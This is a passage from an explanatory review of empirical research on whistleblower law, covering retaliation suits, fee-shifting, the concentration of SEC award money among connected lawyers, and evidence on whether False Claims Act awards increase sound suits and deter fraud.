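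Together, the two main studies support a plausible explanation in which a right to sue makes retaliation less likely or less costly, employees become more willing to complain, and employers notice this and remove hazards before anyone has to complain. Johnson and colleagues observe the right to sue and the injuries, but not the steps between them. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos show that employees complain more when dismissal costs them less. Neither study shows that a right to sue makes employees send more reports to a regulator.

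A study of immigration enforcement offers evidence on how complaints affect safety. Workers at more hazardous sites usually complain to OSHA more often, but Grittner and Johnson (2020) found the reverse at workplaces with larger shares of Hispanic workers, who probably face higher barriers to complaining. When immigration enforcement increased, workplaces with Hispanic workers had fewer complaints and then more injuries. In the later version, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), they argue that employers put less effort into safety once workers were less willing to complain. Enforcement may have changed these workplaces in other ways, but the result makes it more plausible that injuries fell after courts allowed suits because workers became more willing to complain.

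Researchers can also study the missing step by surveying employees who saw wrongdoing about whether they reported it. Miceli, Rehg, Near and Ryan (1999), in *Can Laws Protect Whistle-Blowers?*, compared surveys of US federal employees from 1980, 1983 and 1992, a period in which Congress strengthened their protection. Employees who saw wrongdoing became more likely to report it, but whistleblowers who had identified themselves described more retaliation.

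That finding fits poorly with the theory that protection works by deterring employers from retaliating. Employees may have felt safer even though they were not, or may have become readier to report for other reasons, such as changing attitudes to government waste. The surveys have no comparison group whose legal position stayed the same, so they cannot separate these possibilities. Federal employees also mostly take retaliation claims to an administrative board, not to a jury, so the study is weak evidence of what a right to sue in court would do.

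### Protection can also make reports less informative

Laboratory experiments let researchers see wrongdoing that nobody reports. For *Whistleblower Protection* (2018), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider recruited 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, to play a game for real money. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain 50 points by misbehaving, at the bystander's expense. The employee decided whether to report, and the prosecutor decided whether to investigate. Finally, the employer could dismiss any employee the rules did not protect.

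Some employees were more productive than the replacement the employer could hire, and some were less productive. Employers almost always dismissed the less productive employees when they could, which gave those employees a motive to report falsely if a report would save their jobs.

The researchers compared several sets of rules. One gave employees no protection. Another protected any employee who made a report, which was meant to mimic laws that require only a reasonable belief. A third protected employees only if an investigation confirmed their report.

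| Outcome | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who reported falsely | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees who reported falsely | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
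| Employers of less productive employees who misbehaved | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Employers of more productive employees who misbehaved | 42% | 56% | 46% |

Protection for any report encouraged employees to report real misbehaviour, but it encouraged false reports even more, so the share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%. Prosecutors responded by investigating a smaller share of reports. Multiplying the rates in the table gives the chance that misbehaviour led to a report and then an investigation. That chance fell from about 71% to 63% with a less productive employee, and barely changed with a more productive one, from about 60% to 58%. Employers had no more reason to behave well than before, and their behaviour did not improve. The apparent increase in misbehaviour by employers of productive staff was not statistically significant.

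The prosecutors' incentives explain much of this. A prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating real misbehaviour and lost 20 by investigating an innocent employer, so investigating gained points on average only if more than two thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports was 71% without protection, just above that threshold, and 58% with protection, just below it.

A regulator with different payoffs would have a different threshold. If it gained 40 points for catching real misbehaviour and still lost 20 for a wasted investigation, investigating would be worthwhile whenever more than a third of reports were true. The additional false reports would then waste some investigations but wouldn't justify ignoring all reports. The experiment offers some evidence of this, since prosecutors who had given more money away in a separate sharing game were more likely to investigate reports,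 presumably because they cared more about the bystander's losses.

When confirmation was required, false reports almost disappeared among productive employees, while true reports stayed common. Mechtenberg and colleagues still do not recommend the requirement as a policy, because confirmation can take years outside a laboratory. They cite a German nurse who correctly reported her employer and lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights sided with her. Investigators also make mistakes. When the researchers let investigations miss 30% of real misbehaviour, more employers misbehaved than when investigations were perfect.

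The experiment probably exaggerates how often protection attracts false reports. One click gave an employee complete job security, and every report looked equally credible to the prosecutor. Under American law, employees must describe something they reasonably believe to be wrong, and may then have to pursue a retaliation claim for years. This makes false reports less attractive and honest ones riskier. The increase in violations and penalties that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos observed suggests that, at least in workplace safety, reports can increase without overwhelming the regulator.

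### Can a right that rarely succeeds change behaviour?

Employees who bring retaliation claims have often lost. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly found that in the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley, only 3.6% of employees won at OSHA's initial stage, and 6.5% won on appeal to an administrative judge. He attributed much of this to officials who read the law's protections narrowly. The cases he studied long predate the Supreme Court's ruling for Trevor Murray, which confirmed that employees do not have to prove retaliatory intent.

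Later figures for all the laws that OSHA handles are less bleak but still discouraging. According to Labor Department statistics cited by Mechtenberg and colleagues, the agency dismissed 56% of the 27,921 retaliation cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. The other 44% include settlements and claims that employees withdrew, so they can't all be counted as wins for employees. *COVID-19 Issues Driving Increased OSHA Whistleblower Activity*, by Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, puts dismissals above 95%. That is hard to reconcile with the official figure, unless the firm was counting complaints that OSHA screened out before opening a case.

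The Covid-19 pandemic tested the weakest of these protections, section 11(c). OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2020) reports an analysis by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' rights advocacy group, of the 1,744 pandemic-related retaliation complaints OSHA had received by August 9, 2020. OSHA had opened investigations into one in five and resolved 35, or 2%. In *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*, NELP adds that the agency dismissed more than half without an investigation.

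The 2% figure makes the agency look worse than it was, because the count stopped only a few months into the pandemic. NELP also cites a Labor Department audit that found retaliation investigations took 279 days on average, so most cases could not have finished by August. The dismissals are stronger evidence against the agency, and so is the delay, since an employee who has lost a salary may need to find other work long before an investigator reaches a decision.

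The invented employee from earlier shows why sceptics doubt that a right to sue can change anyone's mind about reporting. She faces a 50% chance of retaliation that would cost her $400,000. If a suit had a 3.6% chance of recovering that money, it would recover $14,400 on average, less than the $40,000 she would pay a lawyer. She would not sue, so her expected cost of reporting would be $200,000, the same as without the right. Even free legal help would only reduce it to $192,800.

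But the right to sue also affects how employers behave. If it made her employer more cautious and reduced the chance of retaliation from 50% to 45%, her expected cost would fall to $180,000, even if she never intended to sue. A large possible judgment can make an employer cautious even when it is unlikely to have to pay. A 3.6% chance of paying $400,000 costs an employer $14,400 on average, while the same chance of paying $5 million costs $180,000.

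OSHA sometimes orders employers to pay large sums. It told the railway company Amtrak to reinstate an employee who had raised concerns about a contractor testing concrete in its tunnels, and to pay him $892,551, including punitive damages, according to Orr & Reno's *Employers Beware*. Such cases may influence employers out of proportion to their number. When the public policy exception spread, legal and management journals published many articles about the danger to employers. Johnson and colleagues quote two lawyers who warned managers in 1984 of an "explosion of wrongful discharge litigation". Sociologists who studied these warnings in 1992 called the threat "inflated". An exaggerated fear of suits could still have made employers more careful, at least until they learned from experience that the risk was smaller.

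The success rate of claims is also a poor measure of deterrence. Employers have the most reason to avoid firing people who could easily prove retaliation, and to settle quickly if they do fire them. That leaves officials and judges to decide the weaker claims. The success rate could therefore be very low whether the right prevented most retaliation or none.

The injury data suggest that employers respond to the threat of a suit, but mainly when the penalties are serious. Section 11(c) poses little threat. Employers face no fines for violating it, and in a 1990 government survey fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley is easier for employees to use but offers no punitive damages, so the 11–13% fall in injuries is a poor estimate of its effect. Even a potentially huge judgment doesn't deter employers if nobody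 sues. Unions may have helped make the threat of a suit credible in the 1980s, but most private-sector employees today would need to find a lawyer willing to take their claim.

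## What fee-shifting and lawyers do to the flow of cases

A lawyer who charges only if the client wins estimates the chance of winning, multiplies it by the fee a win would bring, and compares the result with the cost of the work. Many dismissed employees cannot pay a lawyer by the hour, so whether they can sue may depend on this calculation.

### How a lawyer decides

Suppose a company fires an employee for reporting, and she loses $60,000 in wages before finding another job. A lawyer thinks she has an 80% chance of winning. The case would take 150 hours and cost the lawyer $30,000, at $200 an hour for salaries, rent and other expenses. If the fee is a third of the recovery, a win brings the lawyer $20,000. The expected fee is 80% of that, or $16,000, which is less than the case would cost, so the lawyer turns down a claim that would probably succeed.

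Now suppose a court can order the employer to pay the winner's lawyer $400 an hour. The lawyer would earn $60,000 from a win, which raises the expected fee to $48,000, so the lawyer takes the case. The table compares her claim with two others that need the same amount of work.

| Invented claim | Chance of winning | Expected fee at a third of the recovery | Expected fee at court-ordered hourly rates | Cost of the work |
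|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim for $60,000 | 80% | $16,000 | $48,000 | $30,000 |
| Weak claim for $60,000 | 30% | $6,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Weak claim for $3 million | 10% | $100,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |

At these hourly rates, the lawyer makes money only on claims with a better than even chance of winning, whatever their size. With a percentage fee, a large enough potential award can make up for a low chance of winning. Double back pay would raise the expected percentage fee on the strong claim to $32,000, just enough to cover the cost of the work.

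The example assumes that the lawyer has time to spare. A busy lawyer whose other clients pay $400 an hour would refuse even the strong claim, because taking it would mean giving up $60,000 of certain income for an expected $48,000. An ordinary hourly rate paid only after a win does not compensate for the risk of losing.

An employee can also have a strong retaliation claim when the report was mistaken, since Sarbanes-Oxley requires only that the employee reasonably believed it. So while fee-shifting gives lawyers a reason to reject weak retaliation suits, it does much less to keep mistaken reports from reaching regulators.

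### Why only the employer pays

In most of the world, the loser of a lawsuit pays most of the winner's costs. Under that rule, if the employer in the example spent $150,000 on its defence, the employee would face a 20% chance of having to pay it, an expected cost of $30,000 on a claim worth $60,000. Losing could bankrupt her. One-way fee-shifting removes this danger, though *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights* (Albiston and Nielsen, 2007) describes an exception for frivolous suits in American civil rights laws. The False Claims Act has a similar exception.

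In *Congressional Mobilization of Private Litigants* (2007), the political scientist Sean Farhang shows how fee-shifting combines with other rules. He imagines a plaintiff with a 50% chance of winning $1,000 in a case that costs $1,000 to bring. She would lose $500 on average, so she does not sue. Triple damages turn that loss into an expected gain of $500. If an easier burden of proof also raises her chance of winning to 80%, the expected gain rises to $1,400. One-way fee-shifting then saves her another $800 on average, because she recovers her costs in 80% of cases. Without the other two changes, fee-shifting would save her only $500 on average, and she would break even.

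### How a successful case can leave the lawyer unpaid

Fee-shifting works less well when an employer can settle without paying the lawyer. Suppose an employer offers full back pay but nothing for legal fees. The employee may want to accept, even though the lawyer would then receive no court-ordered fee. If half of the wins in the earlier example ended this way, the expected fee would fall from $48,000 to $24,000, and the lawyer would refuse the case. The lawyer could ask for a share of the settlement instead, but a third of $60,000 was already too little to justify taking the case.

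The Supreme Court made this problem worse in 2001 with its decision in *Buckhannon*. Until then, nearly every federal appeals court had let plaintiffs recover fees if their suit prompted the defendant to change its conduct voluntarily. The Court now required a judgment or a consent decree, which is a court-approved settlement. A defendant who expected to lose could therefore avoid the fees by giving the plaintiff what they wanted just before judgment, a tactic that Albiston and Nielsen call "strategic capitulation". Several appeals courts later refused fees after private settlements too. Employees suing for back pay are less exposed to this tactic than plaintiffs who want only a change of policy, because the employer cannot end a claim for money without paying the money.

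Contracts that force disputes into private arbitration can also put lawyers off, although Sarbanes-Oxley overrides these contracts. The arbitrator may be able to award fees, but if the lawyer expected arbitration to cut the employee's chance of winning from 80% to 45%, the expected fee would be $27,000, less than the cost of the work. *Reforming Dodd-Frank from the Whistleblower's Vantage* (Evans, Sipe and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 Senate bill, still in committee at the time of writing, to void contracts that waive whistleblowers' rights under the SEC programme. No study appears to have measured how far forced arbitration reduces whistleblowers' suits or reports.

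Even a lawyer who will eventually collect a fee may have to wait years for it. Evans and colleagues describe the case of Darren Sewell, a health insurance executive who filed a qui tam suit over Medicare fraud in 2009 and worked extensively with the FBI. He died nearly destitute in 2014. The Justice Department joined the suit in 2016, and his former employer settled only after that. Few small law firms can afford to finance many cases that last this long.

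### The nearest evidence comes from civil rights law

No study isolates the effect of fee-shifting on whistleblower reports. Congress usually creates the fee rule and the right to sue in the same law, so researchers cannot observe employees who could sue but not recover their legal fees. In civil rights law, Congress and the courts have changed the financial rules for rights that already existed. Studies of those changes measure lawsuits, discrimination charges and lawyers' behaviour, which are at best a rough guide to how many employees would report wrongdoing to a regulator.

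The most direct test is Eisenberg and Schwab's study of a 1976 law that added fee-shifting to several older civil rights statutes. They examined suits against state officials for violating constitutional rights and, according to Farhang, found at best "scant evidence" that the law increased the number filed. They suggested that people deciding whether to sue may know less about fee rules than about the damages they could win. An employee who has not yet reported anything, and so has not faced retaliation for it, has even less reason to have looked up the fee rules.

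Farhang studied a change in the damages employees could win. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, sex, religion or national origin. Before 1991, employees who won could recover only back pay and their legal fees. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added punitive damages, compensation for harms such as pain and suffering, and the right to a jury. Employees must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before they can sue under Title VII, so Farhang examined charges filed from 1980 to 2002. After allowing for unemployment, media coverage, judges' ideology and other influences, he estimated that the 1991 act raised charges by 58%.

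Differences between types of charge support his explanation. Sex discrimination charges rose by 83% and religion charges by 130%. Race charges rose by only 36%, probably because an older law already offered similar damages for race discrimination. Age discrimination charges, which the 1991 law did not affect, showed no detectable change. Anita Hill's testimony at Clarence Thomas's Supreme Court confirmation hearings, weeks before the law passed, may have encouraged women to file charges, but it probably does not explain the rise in religion charges. Farhang did not measure whether the additional charges had merit.

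The 1991 law also made lawyers more willing to take cases. Farhang and Spencer (2014), in *Legislating Incentives for Attorney Representation in Civil Rights Litigation*, examined court files from two federal districts in California. In the decade after the law passed, Title VII plaintiffs became substantially more likely to have a lawyer, reversing a ten-year decline. Fee-shifting had been available during both the decline and the rise. Before the change, a committee appointed by Congress had reported that some employees still could not find a lawyer because so little money was at stake. These findings suggest that fee-shifting works better when the client also stands to win a substantial sum.

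*Litigation and Reform* (Farhang, 2011) reports that private suits to enforce federal statutes rose from 3 per 100,000 people in 1967 to 29 in 1996. This growth is often read as evidence for fee-shifting, which Congress added to many laws during that period. But Congress was also creating new rights and larger damages, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from fee-shifting.

*Buckhannon* made fees harder to recover, so it offers a test in the opposite direction. The majority called the fear that plaintiffs with good cases would stop suing "entirely speculative". In 2004 Albiston and Nielsen surveyed 221 public interest organisations that use litigation, and 35% said the decision had made their goals harder to pursue. Only one organisation said it had made them easier. The odds of reporting harm were more than ten times as high for groups working on civil rights, poverty or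 the environment as for other groups. Some respondents said they now took fewer cases, or had trouble finding outside lawyers to take referrals. Others said cases had become harder to settle because they needed a court judgment to collect their fees.

These answers are lawyers' own accounts of how they reacted, and organisations that dislike a ruling may exaggerate the damage. Albiston and Nielsen did not count lost revenue or rejected clients and make no claim about the size of the effect, but their results fit the lawyer's calculation above. Together with Eisenberg and Schwab's finding, these results suggest that fee rules influence which cases lawyers accept, even if the rules have little effect on the total number of suits.

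### Do specialist lawyers find better cases?

If lawyers screen cases well, experienced ones should do better than beginners. The law professor David Engstrom tested this for qui tam suits in *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (2012). He found that firms specialising in whistleblower cases won more often than less experienced firms and exposed larger frauds. People who filed repeatedly won less often than those who filed once, but recovered much more when they won. A repeat filer's low success rate can therefore come from pursuing a few very large frauds rather than from filing carelessly.

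Specialist lawyers may succeed more often partly because of who their clients are. Engstrom also found that managers who file qui tam suits are more likely to succeed than lower-level employees. If managers tend to hire well-known firms, those firms would win more often even without being better at judging evidence.

The government's decisions also complicate the comparison, because they don't depend only on the merits. In *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2013), Engstrom found that the Justice Department's choices about qui tam suits depend partly on its resources and on who the defendant is. The department is less likely to join cases against Fortune 100 companies or leading defence contractors, according to Stanford Law School's *David Freeman Engstrom on Qui Tam*. A law firm that learned which defendants' cases the department tends to join could improve its record without finding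 stronger evidence.

No single firm dominates qui tam filings. Law360's *The Most Active Firms In Public False Claims Cases* reports that the busiest whistleblower firm handled 38 of the 2,429 publicly visible false claims cases filed in federal court from 2016 to 2020, or under 2%. Award money in the tip programmes is much more concentrated.

### Screening or connections?

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, used freedom of information requests to find out who represented the winners of awards from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarises his results through 2020. Both agencies made twice as many awards to people with lawyers as to people without. Represented winners received five times as much money in total from the SEC and 28 times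 as much from the CFTC, so their average award was about 2.5 times as large at the SEC and 14 times at the CFTC.

One firm's clients received a fifth of all the money the SEC awarded, and another firm's clients received two thirds of the CFTC's. About a quarter of the SEC's award money went to clients of lawyers who had worked there. Platt argues that the agencies have in effect handed the job of sorting tips to a small group of well-connected private lawyers. Some former SEC officials have said publicly that they stay in close touch with the agency's investigators and use these relationships to learn about confidential investigations.

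Lawyers typically keep 30 to 40% of an award, plus costs. At 35%, a whistleblower who wins $1 million keeps $650,000 before costs. To leave the whistleblower better off than without a lawyer, the lawyer would have to raise the chance of winning by more than half, for example from 20% to 31%. Platt estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries took as much as $300 million, nearly a third of the programmes' spending. *Going Darker* puts their share of SEC awards at up to 25%.

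Whistleblower Network News obtained the same SEC records and disputed Platt's interpretation. It counted 64 law firms with winning clients, only 12 of which had employed former SEC staff, and 54 winners who had no lawyer. Kohn, a lawyer for whistleblowers, represented the publication in the records request. The counts show that people can win without a lawyer with SEC connections. But they do not refute Platt's point about money, since a few firms can collect most of it even when many firms win something.

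A more basic limitation is that Platt's figures cover only winners, so they don't show how often either group's tips succeed. Suppose people with lawyers won 100 awards and people without them won 50. If lawyers had submitted 1,000 tips and unrepresented people 10,000, lawyers' tips would have succeeded 20 times as often. If the totals had been 5,000 and 2,500, the success rates would have been identical. Some winners also hired a lawyer only after the SEC had begun investigating or had made a preliminary decision on their award, so the lawyer cannot have screened the original tip. In the journal version of *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, Platt writes more cautiously that represented tipsters "appear to significantly outperform" others.

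Even complete success rates could have more than one explanation. Lawyers may select people with good evidence, or help them present it clearly. Investigators may also give more attention to an email from a former colleague than to an online form from a stranger. If lawyers mainly select or improve tips, their fees pay for work that helps the agency. But if connections matter most, a whistleblower with equally good evidence and no well-connected lawyer is at a disadvantage, and the agency may miss the violation.

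To learn whether tips from former SEC lawyers have an advantage because of the lawyers' connections or because the lawyers choose their clients well, researchers would need the SEC's records of every tip, including the date a lawyer became involved, whether staff opened an investigation and what they found. If connections won attention for weak tips, investigations prompted by these lawyers would uncover violations less often than other investigations. If the lawyers chose their clients well, their tips would lead to violations at least as often. The agency could also have staff rate the evidence in a sample of tips with the lawyers' names removed. If tips from connected lawyers lost their advantage, that would suggest that connections had helped them. If they still scored higher, researchers could compare what clients first told their lawyers with what the lawyers submitted, to see whether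 the lawyers had found better evidence or written it up better. Lawyers' duty of confidentiality would make those records very hard to obtain.

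## Do larger awards bring more and sounder cases? Evidence from the False Claims Act

Researchers rarely see tips, because agencies keep them confidential. Qui tam suits are easier to study because most eventually become public, including what the whistleblower alleged, whether the Justice Department joined and whether the company settled. Dey and colleagues used these records to test whether larger awards bring more suits, as Kohn expects, and whether the additional suits have merit, which critics of awards doubt.

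### Three rulings that raised the payoff

The study covers 5,138 suits filed from 1994 to 2012. Three court rulings in that period increased what a whistleblower could expect to win, and each applied in only one of the country's twelve judicial regions, known as circuits.

In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that the Justice Department could not veto a settlement in a suit it had declined to join. Whistleblowers there could then offer a company a broad release from future claims in exchange for a larger payment. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, held that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint, so a whistleblower could raise the claim as more evidence emerged. The researchers report that in 2007 the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, approved penalties far greater than the government's losses. Total settlements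 rose in the affected areas after these rulings, which suggests that suits became more lucrative.

Each circuit contains several districts, where whistleblowers file their suits. In its simplest form, the researchers' model is

ln(1 + suits) = β × ruling + district effects + year effects

Here "ruling" equals one in the districts and years to which a favourable ruling applied, and zero otherwise. The estimate of β was 0.069, or about 6.9% more suits. The researchers used similar models for how long the government investigated and how the suits ended.

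| Outcome | Average | Change after a ruling | Range across four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits per district per year | 2.9 | 6.9% more | 5.0–10.7% |
| Length of government investigation | 409 days | 36.5% longer | 29–40% |
| Share of suits the government joined | 18.0% | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.0–5.2 points |
| Share of suits that settled | 18.5% | 3.0 percentage points higher | 1.9–3.1 points |

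The article's text gives the last two changes as percentages, but its tables show they are percentage points. The share of suits the government joined rose from about 18% to 21%, a relative increase of nearly a fifth.

The increase in suits is small and uncertain. An average district gets roughly one more suit every four or five years. The increase is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level in three of the four models, and the simplest model is compatible with anything from no increase to a rise of about 15%. The data also omit about 2,500 suits from the period that were still under seal, many because the government had not finished investigating them.

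Two of the rulings are also imperfect natural experiments. The data begin in 1994, the year of the Ninth Circuit's ruling, so they cover almost no earlier period for comparison. That part of the estimate depends mainly on what happened after 2001, when the researchers think the advantage ended because the same court made it possible to challenge triple damages as excessive. For the Seventh Circuit, they cite a trial court's decision, which other courts did not have to follow.

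A whistleblower can sue in any district where the company does business, so a favourable ruling might draw suits away from districts it doesn't cover. Dey and colleagues found no drop in those districts, but the increase was so small that a matching loss spread across the rest of the country would be hard to detect.

Because lawyers follow appeals-court rulings and few employees do, some of the additional suits may have come from employees who were already willing to sue but had not found a lawyer.

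### Were the additional suits sound?

Dey and colleagues found that when awards were larger, the government rejected fewer suits quickly and joined a larger share, the opposite of what we would expect if larger awards mainly attracted opportunists. They treat longer investigations as a sign of merit because the Justice Department has little reason to spend months on an obviously empty claim. Heese, Krishnan and Ramasubramanian had earlier found that the department spends longer investigating the suits it eventually joins.

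Investigations can take longer for other reasons. Government lawyers may fall behind when more suits arrive but their budget stays the same. A complicated allegation takes time to check even if it is false, and a larger potential recovery may justify more work on a doubtful case.

The 36.5% figure may also largely reflect how the researchers handled years without suits. Their tables include all 94 districts in all 19 years, but at least a quarter of these 1,786 entries had no suits. The researchers appear to record the length of investigation for those entries as zero days. On the logarithmic scale they use, going from zero to 400 days is a much larger increase than going from 400 to 800. If 6% of the entries went from no suit to one suit with a 400-day investigation, the average on this scale would rise by 0.06 × ln(401), or about 0.36. That would produce nearly the whole effect without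 lengthening the investigation of any existing suit.

The same problem affects the outcomes, because a district with no suits is recorded as one where the government joined 0% of them. If the government joined suits in those previously empty entries at its usual rate of a quarter, the measured share would rise by 1.5 points. Suits of ordinary quality could therefore explain about half of the 3.2-point increase.

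The rulings may also have changed how the government and companies behaved. The researchers suggest that the Justice Department might join more suits in the Ninth Circuit to police settlements it could no longer veto. Companies there may have settled more because they no longer needed the department's consent, and companies in the other two circuits because they had more to lose at trial. Both changes could have happened even if whistleblowers' evidence was no better.

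To check whether enforcement had changed, Dey and colleagues looked at False Claims Act suits that the department files without a whistleblower. The rulings affected these suits much less, so the department had probably not simply become more aggressive in the affected districts. This check is less useful for the Ninth Circuit, where the ruling concerned only whistleblowers' suits.

Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) sounded more worried in a draft two years earlier. They wrote that only 30% of suits settled, "raising the concern" that awards trigger many meritless allegations. The settlement rate in the published study is just as low, but it is an average across all suits. The comparison of districts shows what happened when the payoff grew. Suppose 25 of 100 suits settle, and a larger award brings seven more suits, of which two settle. Most suits still fail, but the larger award has not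 lowered the settlement rate.

Hutt and Dolinsky are therefore right that most qui tam suits recover nothing. But the evidence gives little support to the fear that larger awards bring mostly worthless suits, and employees did not become detectably less likely to report the problem internally first. It is much less certain that larger awards improve the average suit. The study cannot test Hutt and Dolinsky's proposed $15 million cap, because the rulings did not apply specifically to the very largest awards.

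Kohn hopes that uncapped awards will attract senior executives. Of the employees who sued, 4% were upper managers, 27% were middle managers and 59% were rank-and-file staff. Executives make up a small part of any workforce, so 4% is not necessarily low. Upper managers' suits settled somewhat more often than those of rank-and-file staff (33% against 25%), but upper managers brought only 69 suits.

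### What whistleblowers lose and gain

Most of the employees who sued reported that their employer had already retaliated against them. Of the 897 who had first complained internally, 505 (56%) said they were fired, and 31% reported no retaliation. Dey and colleagues put dismissals at 37% because they divide by the 1,355 employer responses that employees described, and some employees described several.

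The researchers found profiles on a professional networking site for 89 whistleblowers from listed companies. On average, they spent 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile, so these figures probably understate the consequences.

To estimate the lasting cost, the researchers matched 86 of these whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position. Over ten years, the whistleblowers' annual income was about 8.6%, or $6,500, lower than if it had followed their colleagues'. But the researchers measured income by the median income of the neighbourhood where a person lived, so someone who lost half their salary but kept their house would show no loss.

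In the first year, whistleblowers were also 7.7 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to face a court judgment or a lien (a creditor's legal claim on property). The gap later shrank to about two points. Whistleblowers were no more likely to go bankrupt, divorce or get a criminal record.

Dey and colleagues compare these losses with an expected award of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying the 18.5% settlement rate by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a typical whistleblower's share of 20%. But that average settlement already seems to include zeros for districts and years with no settlements, which would mean the calculation allows for the chance of failure twice.

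Other figures in their article give a much higher average. Whistleblowers received more than $7 billion from 12,643 suits filed between 1987 and 2018, or about $550,000 per suit. A whistleblower who paid a lawyer 35% of that would keep about $360,000 before tax, twice the $180,000 that reporting costs in the earlier invented example.

Few whistleblowers receive close to the average award, because most suits end without a settlement and a few very large recoveries raise the average. The programme can therefore pay whistleblowers a lot in total while leaving most of them with nothing to offset their losses. Those who win wait an average of four years after filing.

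### The comparison with health care

An earlier study compared industries instead of courts. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined who exposed 216 American corporate frauds from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed the most, 17%, followed by the media and regulators outside the financial markets, with 13% each. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often bring qui tam suits, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

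This difference is far larger than the 6.9% increase that Dey and colleagues found. That may be because it compares an industry where awards are common with industries where they are rare, which is a bigger change than raising an existing award.

It is also weaker evidence that awards cause reporting, because health care differs from other industries in other ways that could affect reporting. Overbilling often involves the work of nurses and clerks, so more employees may know about it, and a sense of duty to patients may make them more willing to speak. Dey and colleagues control for lasting differences of this kind by following the same districts over time. Dyck, Morse and Zingales could not do the same, because health care workers could bring qui tam suits throughout the period.

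The employees' share also depends on how many frauds others expose. Suppose employees expose 10 frauds in each of two industries. If auditors, journalists and regulators expose another 40 in one industry but only 10 in the other, the employees' share is 20% in the first and 50% in the second, even though employees reported equally often. The health care sample is also small, since the overall figure of 17% implies that it contains only about one in nine of the frauds, or some two dozen.

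### Less fraud after the suits

More suits help the government partly by recovering money and partly by discouraging fraud. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis (2023), measures the deterrent effect in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. The study covers four types of alleged fraud, which led to dozens of suits against hundreds of healthcare providers.

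For each type, Leder-Luis compared Medicare's spending on the disputed treatment with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of similar treatments that the suits did not concern. Leder-Luis chose treatments on which spending had followed the same path before the suits, so any gap that opened afterwards is an estimate of the suits' effect. Spending on some disputed treatments had grown unusually fast, and few other treatments had grown in the same way at the same time, so Leder-Luis also used treatments that had followed a similar path in different years.

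In the five years after whistleblowers filed the suits, Medicare spent $18.9 billion less on the disputed treatments than expected from the controls, after subtracting extra spending on substitutes. Settlements in the same cases brought in $1.9 billion. Running the whole system of whistleblower suits cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018, not counting what companies and whistleblowers spent on lawyers.

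Each dollar recovered under the False Claims Act does not necessarily prevent ten dollars of fraud, because Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful suits, and the ratio of savings to settlements varied widely among the four types. A fall in spending can also include legitimate treatment that nervous doctors stopped providing, although a separate analysis of kyphoplasty, a treatment for spinal fractures, found no evidence that the suits harmed patients. The study also didn't compare the law with having no law, so it doesn't show how many of the whistleblowers would have come forward without an award.

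Leder-Luis also points out that whistleblowers receive a share of what the government recovers for past fraud, but nothing for the fraud their suits prevent. Suppose a new billing scheme would cost Medicare $10 million over the next few years, but a suit today would recover only $2 million. With a 50% chance of winning and a 20% share, the whistleblower and lawyer can expect $200,000. If the case would cost them $250,000, they have no financial reason to sue, even though stopping the scheme early would save the government far more than that.

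Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes a broader test of deterrence by Heemin Lee of Baruch College, who used state versions of the False Claims Act and the shareholdings of state pension funds. If a state had such a law and its pension fund owned shares in a company, a person who exposed accounting fraud at that company could seek an award, wherever the company was based. A company's exposure to whistleblowers therefore changed when a state passed such a law or its pension fund bought or sold the company's shares.

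Exposure to a state law lowered the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. For a company with a 10% chance of committing fraud, the chance would fall to 9.3%. The SEC's award programme had a similar effect on companies that had not been exposed to a state law. Audit fees also fell by about 5% after exposure to state laws, possibly because auditors thought fraud had become less likely.

Lee used models to infer fraud from warning signs such as inflated sales and overstated inventory, so some companies may have become better at hiding fraud instead of stopping it. State pension funds may also press companies for more accurate accounts. The SEC programme added protection against retaliation as well as awards, so its effect cannot be attributed to the awards alone.

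Dey and colleagues did not measure deterrence. If larger awards also deterred fraud, leaving less to expose, the proportion of frauds that employees report could have risen by more than 6.9%.

### A larger award is not a new award

The three rulings raised the value of an award that Congress had already made attractive in 1986. By then, lawyers were advertising for clients, and the Justice Department had staff to examine their suits. A country or agency that introduces awards might see a much larger response than 6.9%, because many employees would go from having no chance of payment to having some. The response might also be smaller, at least at first, if few employees knew about the programme and few lawyers had experience with it. Lee's work comes closer to measuring the effect of introducing an award, but it measures signs of fraud rather than reports.

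The research also concerns fraud, mostly fraud that caused a loss a court can calculate. It can't show how employees would respond to an award for reporting a danger that has cost the government nothing, or how large that award would need to be.

### The constitutional challenge

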